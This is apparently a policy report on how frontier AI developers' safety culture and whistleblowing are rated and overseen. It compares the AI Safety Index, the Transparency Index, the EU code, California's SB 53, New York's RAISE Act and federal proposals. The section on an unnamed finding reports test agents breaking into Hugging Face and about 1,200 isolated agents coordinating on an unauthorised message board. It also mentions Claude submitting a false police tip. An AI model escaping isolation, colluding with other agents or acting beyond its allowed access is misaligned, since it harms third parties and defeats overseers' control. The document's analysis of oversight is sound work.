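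Meta enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The reviewers gave Meta a D+ for governance and commented that this case and others like it had lowered the grade. Averaged with Meta's grades in the other five domains, the D+ produced an overall score of 1.32.

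Meta's policy scored only one point less than Anthropic's, but Meta received a lower grade than Anthropic's B. The reviewers must have given structure or track record considerable weight, though nobody outside the panel can tell which counted for more. They also wrote that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba didn't match their policies.

The evidence on track records has a serious gap because it consists mostly of disputes that reached a court or a newspaper. If an engineer reports a problem and a manager fixes it, outsiders will probably never hear about it. The institute found no reported cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers thought this left them little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of known retaliation.

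Many of the disputes also have little to do with AI. The recent cases listed for Google DeepMind include a Google sales employee whose claims a tribunal dismissed, a former director at Google's cloud business, and an AI engineer who says Google fired him for protesting against its military work, which Google denies. In Alibaba's case, from 2021, the company fired an employee who had publicly accused her manager of sexual assault. Such cases may show how a corporation treats people who complain, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a researcher there could delay the release of a model.

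A staff survey would be more direct evidence. The institute's example of best practice is an anonymous survey in which at least 70 percent of employees agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. It records no such survey at any of the nine companies, and no common survey across them like the one that APRA, the Australian regulator, gave to staff at 61 institutions. The 70 percent threshold is a fixed standard and a fairly demanding one, since 65 percent of staff at the three Irish banks felt able to speak up about behaviour they thought wrong.

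### How firm the ranking is

Anthropic's first place doesn't depend much on how the domains are weighted. It leads OpenAI in every domain except risk assessment, where both have a C+. That grade covers a range of 0.4 points, so any lead OpenAI has there must be smaller than 0.4. Anthropic's overall lead of 0.38 is equivalent to 2.28 points summed over the six domains. Even if OpenAI led by the full 0.4 in risk assessment, Anthropic would lead by 2.68 points across the other five, an average of about 0.54. The two companies would then tie only if risk assessment had a weight *w* such that 0.4*w* = 0.54(1 − *w*), which is 57 percent, compared with its actual weight of 17 percent.

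The order lower down is much less secure. Z.ai scored 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud, although Alibaba's letter grade was at least as good in every domain and better in governance. This is possible because the published letters leave out fractions of a grade. If one reviewer had given Alibaba a D- instead of an F in one domain, its overall score would have risen by at least 0.017, probably enough to put it ahead of Z.ai. Leaving out the domain on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba did relatively well, would put both of them and xAI somewhere between 0.64 and 0.78, too close to rank from the published grades.

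Readers can't check how much the results depend on particular experts. The institute names the seven experts but keeps their individual grades confidential, and it doesn't report how often they agreed. It also took some of its evidence on safety frameworks from SaferAI, another non-profit that rates developers. Any agreement between the two organisations' ratings is partly due to this shared evidence.

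The clearest pattern is that all five companies that answered the questions rank above the four that didn't. If answering had nothing to do with the scores, such a perfect split would happen one time in 126. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering also raises the score directly, because it gives the reviewers evidence they wouldn't otherwise have and is itself one of the 37 indicators. xAI answered in the previous edition but not in this one, and fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers had other reasons to mark it down, so not answering explains at most part of the fall.

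Missing information counts as zero in the scores for whistleblowing policies. Google has no public whistleblowing policy for its AI work, and its score of 5.6 rests largely on its survey answers. Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing part of the survey and scored 0.0. It may have a bad policy, a good one that it keeps private, or none.

The ranking also depends on how the items are weighted. The published scores of 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google and 5.4 for OpenAI are averages of the five groups, which contain four to eight items each. If all 29 items counted equally, Google would have 171 marks out of 290, Anthropic 170 and OpenAI 169. Google's published score also doesn't quite match its listed marks, which come to 5.8 by the institute's own method and would put Google first. A supervisor could reasonably say that these three policies are about equally good, but not that one is best.

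### What the transparency index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the general-purpose models on which they and others build products. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Seven companies prepared their own reports. The researchers, mainly from Stanford and other American universities, compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

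Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. They resolved their disagreements by discussion and then sent every company its provisional scores. The companies' corrections and new disclosures raised the scores by almost 10 points on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19. The seven companies in the middle of the ranking scored between 26 and 46, so a 19-point gain could move a company from near the bottom of this group to near the top.

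Researchers can agree this often because it is usually clear whether a company has published something. They would find it much harder to agree on whether employees are afraid. But an index built on disclosure can show very little about culture. Only three of the 100 indicators concern accountability: whether a company discloses who reviews a model before release, its whistleblower protection policy, and its commitments to governments. A company earns the whistleblowing point even if no employee would dare use the policy. It can also earn a point by saying that it lacks the information, for example because only its cloud provider knows how much energy it used.

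Disclosure can still help people study safety culture. One indicator covers how the people who develop and release a model are organised, which could show whether safety staff report to the executive in charge of products. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed this, and none of them is a frontier developer.

The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic scored highest among the frontier developers but earned less than half of the points. If Wan and colleagues had scored only frontier developers, Anthropic might have looked like a model of openness, but IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more. A frontier developer could reply that IBM has less to hide from competitors. IBM puts the total cost of one of its Granite 3 models at about $10 million, far less than the leading developers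 spend.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025, but the researchers had changed the test. In 2025, 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were exactly the same as before, and some had been made stricter. The researchers also added companies that scored badly. These changes can't explain the whole decline, because companies fared so differently on the same new test. Amazon lost two points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. In some cases, a company had stopped disclosing information it used to disclose.

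### Companies of different kinds

The rated companies differ in who owns them and who can overrule their managers. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. A trust whose five members have no financial stake in Anthropic will eventually choose most of its board. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, and a non-profit foundation controls it. Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, so its leaders may not make the final decision on a release. xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation in 2024, and SpaceX bought it in February 2026.

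The Chinese developers operate under different laws and release their models differently. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, as Mistral often does. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can't take the model back or see what everyone does with it, so comparing how well such a company and OpenAI monitor their users makes little sense. Testing before release matters more for open-weight models, and researchers can compare that across all nine companies.

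China also relies more on binding rules and official standards, while American companies have often made voluntary commitments. Chinese law requires security assessments before some AI services launch, with fines of up to 5 percent of turnover for violations. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of these laws so they wouldn't assume that a company without a voluntary pledge also lacked the practice. The summary helps reviewers judge published safety frameworks, but it helps less with whistleblowing. China has no legal framework for protecting people who report AI dangers, so employees there may stay silent for reasons that a change in company culture wouldn't remove.

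Differences between the companies make any single score for culture unreliable. Google employs many times more people than Anthropic, most of them outside AI, so it will have more disputes with employees even if it treats them just as well. Dividing the number of disputes by the number of employees would correct for size, but not for how closely journalists watch each company or how easily its employees can sue.

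Comparing companies on one practice avoids much of this, because any company can confirm within seven days that it has received an employee's report, whoever owns it. The institute gave OpenAI's policy 10 for this and the other eight policies zero. Only Anthropic got more than 2 for letting an employee exchange messages with investigators anonymously. Only Google got any marks for letting employees appeal against the outcome of an investigation, and only Meta got any for training staff in how the reporting system works.

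No company is best at everything, so each can learn from the others. If one company copied the best-scoring practice on each of the 29 items, it would score 7.8 out of 10 under the institute's method, compared with Anthropic's 5.7. Companies can learn from each other in this way without anyone deciding which has the best culture.

But copying couldn't raise a company's score above 7.8. Every company scored zero on five of the items, including checks for retaliation after a case closes and outside certification of the whistleblowing system. The institute could identify these gaps only because it took most of its list from international standards for whistleblowing in all industries. Some companies may do these things without saying so, and a supervisor could find out by asking.

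### Whether ratings change what companies do

The best evidence of an effect comes from the transparency index. Fourteen companies submitted reports for the 2024 edition, and they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) credits the index "in tandem with other interventions" with improving transparency. The evidence that it increased disclosure is convincing, because much of the information first appeared in reports that companies wrote for the index. It doesn't show that companies changed how they worked.

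The effect also seems to have faded. In 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies, and only seven agreed to submit reports. One company that declined said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, another thought this kind of transparency didn't suit a company that sells to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. The index did prompt some companies to reveal for the first time how they protect their models from theft.

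All five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, a public ranking discourages the worst behaviour without starting the race to the top that Bryan Stirewalt, the former Dubai regulator, hoped for among banks. There could be other reasons, such as copyright lawsuits, which give the companies facing them good reason not to describe their training data however they rank.

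The evidence is thinner for the AI Safety Index. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of its previous edition, Cumming (2025) called the participation of five companies a win for transparency. Five also took part in 2026, but xAI did not. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after it published a more detailed safety framework and tested its models more thoroughly. It may have made these changes to get a better grade, but deadlines under American and European laws were also approaching, and its AI business had new leaders. The top four companies weakened their pledges to pause despite their good grades.

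The effect of ratings would be easier to detect in practices that no law requires. Outside certification of whistleblowing systems may be one such practice, and no company has earned a mark for it yet.

Companies have said little in public about what they think is wrong with the AI Safety Index. Google DeepMind objected in July 2025 that ratings published that month didn't reflect all of its safety work. The objection is reasonable, because reviewers can't give credit for work they don't know about. They also can't check what companies tell them, and the institute says it has to assume that official reports are truthful. Ratings could therefore be too low for an honest company that says little and too high for a dishonest one that says a lot.

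A company could also object to the rater. The institute organised an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Endorsing the letter is one of the 37 indicators, and Z.ai's chief executive is the only one of the nine to have signed. Z.ai placed fifth, 0.01 ahead of Alibaba, so the signature may have decided their order. A different conflict of interest arose at the transparency index when one of its authors took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues write that the scores were already final and that a colleague reviewed his work independently. A government supervisor would need similar safeguards, as well as the power to obtain the internal evidence that neither group of raters can see.

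## Laws and proposals for overseeing frontier AI developers

Governments have started to demand some of the internal evidence that the public ratings lack. The European Union and California have laws in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has three major bills before it but has passed none. Culture is a small part of these laws and bills. Most rely on company documents, incident reports and tests of models, and no authority yet observes an AI developer's executives making decisions, as DNB does with Dutch boards.

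### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, with stricter duties for the most capable models, which it classifies as posing "systemic risk". In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code's safety chapter may shape what people expect of AI developers worldwide.

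Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The chapter gives seven examples of what would indicate one:

1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
2. Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
3. Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the people who assess risks have enough independence to be unbiased.
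4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to raise them and understand the framework.
5. Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports.
6. The company tells its workers about its whistleblower policy every year.
7. The company doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

A bank supervisor would recognise most of this list. The seven items are examples joined by "and/or", so a company needn't show all of them. The fourth is the closest to APRA's staff survey in Australia, but the code doesn't set common questions or a minimum percentage, or require companies to publish the results. If each company writes its own questions, nobody will be able to compare different companies' answers.

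The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for these models. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The AI Office can now request information, obtain access to models and have them recalled. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Act's provisions on these models cover documents, information and the models themselves, and don't mention interviewing employees or sitting in on meetings. It would also be hard to fine a company just because its staff are afraid to speak up, since the Act requires the company to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a healthy culture is one way to do that.

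The EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The AI Office receives the full reports on each model, and the public gets summaries only where they help to assess or reduce the risks. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk, so anyone could see which companies a general finding about risk culture might describe.

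### Whether the signatories are peers

More than two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, but most of them don't develop models near the frontier, so the safety chapter doesn't apply to them. It plausibly applies to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The last of these signed only that chapter. Meta refused to sign any of the code, and no Chinese developer had signed.

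Seven companies make a better peer group than three. By the method applied earlier to the Australian banks, a company would have to be 2.8 standard deviations from the average of the other six to stand out. If the AI Office left out Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral because their models trail the leaders', a company would have to be 5.0 standard deviations from the average of the other three. The seven also differ widely in size, from Mistral, a start-up, to Microsoft, which has more than 200,000 employees.

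The AI Office isn't limited to signatories, since the Act also binds Meta and any Chinese developer that offers such a model in Europe. It could conduct a horizontal review in writing by asking all of them the same question at the same time, such as how many safety reports from staff led to a change.

The code also relies on a kind of peer comparison, because it defines "best practice" as whatever the providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. A handful of developers could lower this standard together by agreeing that little more is possible, much as water companies could all let their costs rise.

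### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The governor vetoed a tougher bill in 2024 and then convened a group of experts to propose a policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists a full shutdown capability among the vetoed bill's requirements that SB 53 dropped.

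SB 53 covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, but most duties fall on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million, probably five to seven companies. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't say how strict the framework should be. A developer can therefore break the law by failing to keep a promise that isn't in its rivals' frameworks. A supervisor has a fixed standard for each company, but the standard differs between companies, and each company has a reason to promise less.

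California learns about events inside AI companies in three ways. Large developers regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, they must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. Employees who work on these risks can take concerns to the attorney general, and the law protects them from retaliation. The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and brief their directors on it every quarter.

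*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own safety practices but gives government bodies the power to check their claims. Checking claims about safety culture depends almost entirely on employees who come forward, and SB 53 gives California's officials no right to interview those who don't. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, while the EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million.

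From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents, and the attorney general must publish one on the employees' reports. Both annual reports must contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

New York's RAISE Act covers much the same companies. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, it gives them 72 hours to report an incident and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office to assess large developers and publish annual reports, within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers. The office could borrow examiners from elsewhere in the department, much as Ireland borrowed them from the Netherlands. But the fines are small, and the people whose behaviour matters most work mainly in California.

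A developer may have to report the same incident to several authorities. If their confidentiality rules allow it, the authorities could compare these reports, which requires no data from other developers. If a company described an event more candidly to EU regulators than to California's, it would be worth asking why.

### Federal promises and bills

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines that followed in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, each is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review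 compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Each company hires its own auditor, and the published commitments include no common list of questions, so the six audits are not a horizontal review even though they happen at roughly the same time. Nvidia may also be a poor comparison for the others because it mainly makes chips.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations to check the models. The SAFE AI Act, which exists only as a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they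 are used, even internally. Targeted News Service dates the draft's release to 2 December.

The SAFE draft comes closest to the Federal Reserve's standing teams at large banks. Its evaluators would be there to test models rather than study management, but by working in the company every day they would notice if managers pressed them to hurry or if engineers stopped talking when they came in. They would test the models against government standards, so that part of their work wouldn't require comparing developers. They would also face the risk of capture that led the New York Fed to move examiners out of the banks. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it passed, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

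Who employs the evaluators matters more when there are few companies. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would let developers pay evaluators as long as the fee doesn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That rule prevents the crudest kind of bribery, but an evaluator with three equal clients would still lose a third of its income if one of them hired someone else. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that with roughly five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a private industry that would have to be built from nothing.

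### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. No law has created a similar body for AI, but *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) lists supporters of the idea, including Google, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis and, according to press reports, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

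Thomas's version would require every company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations to join. Staff would audit each model from the choice of training data through monitoring after release, including models used only inside the company. They could order extra tests or closer monitoring, and a government supervisor could impose large fines or suspend a model. A fee on computing power would pay for the scheme. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each. The New York Fed had a team of 21 for each large bank, and teams of that size for three developers would cost $63 million a year.

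Thomas also proposes that each developer name safety officers, who would need a licence to sign off on important tests and would form a committee across the companies. This is promising for safety culture because it works with few firms. An officer who could lose a licence has a personal reason not to sign off on a bad test, and can ask a colleague at another company whether refusing is reasonable.

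FINRA names the firms it disciplines but keeps most examination findings private. Its annual report describes common weaknesses without identifying the firms that had them. An AI oversight body with only five member companies couldn't keep them anonymous as easily in such a report.

The table sets the schemes side by side. The numbers of companies are estimates except for the accord.

| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Developers covered | Internal evidence | Confidentiality | Power to act |
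|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Act is law, code is voluntary | About seven large signatories, plus others that offer models in Europe | Documents, information, access to models | Public gets summaries without trade secrets | Fines up to 3% of turnover, restrictions, recalls |
| SB 53 (California) | Law | Five to seven | Incident reports, risk summaries, employees' reports | Public gets anonymised totals | Up to $1 million per violation |
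| RAISE Act (New York) | Law, in effect from January 2027 | Five to seven | Incident reports, assessments by the new office | Office publishes annual reports, companies may redact their own | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six | Whatever each company shows its auditor | Each company controls what it releases | None |
| FINRA-style body | Proposal | Perhaps five | Audits across a model's life | If it copied FINRA, private findings and public penalties | Binding rules, extra tests, fines, suspension |
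| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | About five | Government evaluators inside the company | Federal law already bars officials from revealing trade secrets | Blocking a release, limits on the growth of capabilities |

### An unnamed finding about a famous incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

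A supervisor who described this incident without naming the company could still reveal which one it was with two details, neither of them a name, date or place. "One developer reported a safety incident" could mean any of about five companies. "At one developer, a model acted on outside systems during an evaluation" narrows it to two obvious candidates, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including submitting a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Adding that hundreds of agents took part, or that the target was another technology company, points to OpenAI.

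Politicians and campaigners already describe AI companies' conduct without naming the companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, quotes her as saying that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". She named no company, but readers who had followed the news would have known which ones she meant.

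Identifying OpenAI does little harm here, since everyone knows about the break-in and California has sued the company over it. Identifying it could do more harm if the supervisor were reporting a finding about culture linked to the incident, for example if examiners learned that junior staff had noticed odd behaviour beforehand and hadn't thought it their place to report it. (There is no evidence that this happened.) Mentioning the break-in would then reveal something new and damaging about OpenAI. If the supervisor left it out, it could safely write that "at one developer, some staff hesitated to report a problem", but this is true of nearly every large organisation and would teach the other developers nothing.

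The July break-in may not appear in California's first report, because lawyers could dispute whether it meets SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

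Totals can also reveal what an individual company reported. If three developers reported seven incidents in total and one had already announced that it reported three, a developer that reported two could work out that the third had also reported two. The usual minimum of three contributors wouldn't prevent this, because the announcement effectively leaves only two developers in the total.

A more serious danger is that the attorney general's report on whistleblowers could expose an employee who complained. SB 53's special protection covers only employees who work on catastrophic risks, and perhaps ten of them know about a particular problem. Managers who read a summary of the complaint could recognise their own company and try to work out which of the ten made it. Having more developers wouldn't prevent this, because managers know what happened at their own company. The attorney general can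 protect the employee only by keeping the summary vague or waiting to publish it.

### Force without a peer group

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including the newly released Fable 5. The models returned on 1 July. Thomas writes that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, and that both sets of restrictions ended through informal negotiations.

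The government didn't need to show that Anthropic was worse than its rivals, and it got what it wanted much faster than APRA did with the Australian bank ANZ. The action was also easier to use than the indictment that helped destroy Arthur Andersen. Customers who lost access to Anthropic's best models could turn to OpenAI or Google for three weeks, and Anthropic survived.

Withdrawing a model is a poor way to change how people in a company behave. In August, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) complained that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". A company that doesn't know what it did wrong can only ask what would satisfy the official in charge, and its rivals learn even less.

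Legal force could still support gentler methods, as it does in nuclear power. An AI developer might take a finding about its culture more seriously if the same authority could delay its next model. The threat would work better with written rules. According to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required the government to justify an emergency order at a hearing and fined violators up to $10 million per violation per day. The sponsor has since revised the bill.

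### What the developers can do in return

Although the government can stop a model, it can't easily judge one without help. Khan points out that testing frontier models requires access to the models, the latest methods and people with the same expertise as the developers, and the government currently has none of these. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, which Khan analyses, would have the government develop its tests with the companies it is testing. Khan notes that the government could instead acquire the expertise itself, but this would take longer.

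Few people are available to give states independent advice on frontier AI developers. *Trust but Verify* had 13 authors and five advisers. By the time it came out, one author worked for Anthropic, another had joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and one adviser worked for OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly, but a state that wants independent advice on two companies will have trouble getting it if those companies can hire the advisers.

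Developers can also threaten to leave. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. The threat is weaker than it sounds, because the Act applies to models offered in Europe wherever the developer is based, so escaping it would mean giving up European customers. A developer that moved from California to Texas would still be subject to federal law, and one that moved abroad would have to take along models whose export the US government can restrict, as it showed in June. Developers could more realistically withhold a product from one region, which is a greater risk for a small market with strict rules than for the United States.

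Lobbying has probably mattered more so far. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each published a plan for federal regulation in June. Anthropic's later draft bill would override some state laws. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic called the proposals sensible.

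The companies don't always agree, though. Anthropic proposed in June that the government should be able to block a release, while OpenAI's plan wouldn't give the government's evaluators that power. The developers haven't always won, either, since none of the three main bills in Congress would override stronger state laws. ARI (2026) and other groups had asked the Senate in September not to override those laws, and warned that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

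An industry-run body would give the developers influence from the inside. Thomas tries to limit this influence by giving independent members two or three more board seats than the industry. But new independent members would need majority support from both groups on the board, a rule meant to win them the industry's respect. If three developers had one seat each, any two of them could keep out a candidate they found too strict. Thomas would replace these company seats with elected ones once membership passed a certain size, which an industry of three to five companies might never reach.

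Thomas expects rivalry to help because any rule will burden some developers more than others, and those it burdens least will want the body to enforce it. His argument seems right for a rule on something such as securing data centres, where one company may be far ahead, but it is less convincing for a rule that lets safety staff delay any launch. Such a rule could slow down every member, so they would have little reason to adopt it unless the government supervisor could write it for them, which Thomas's plan allows.
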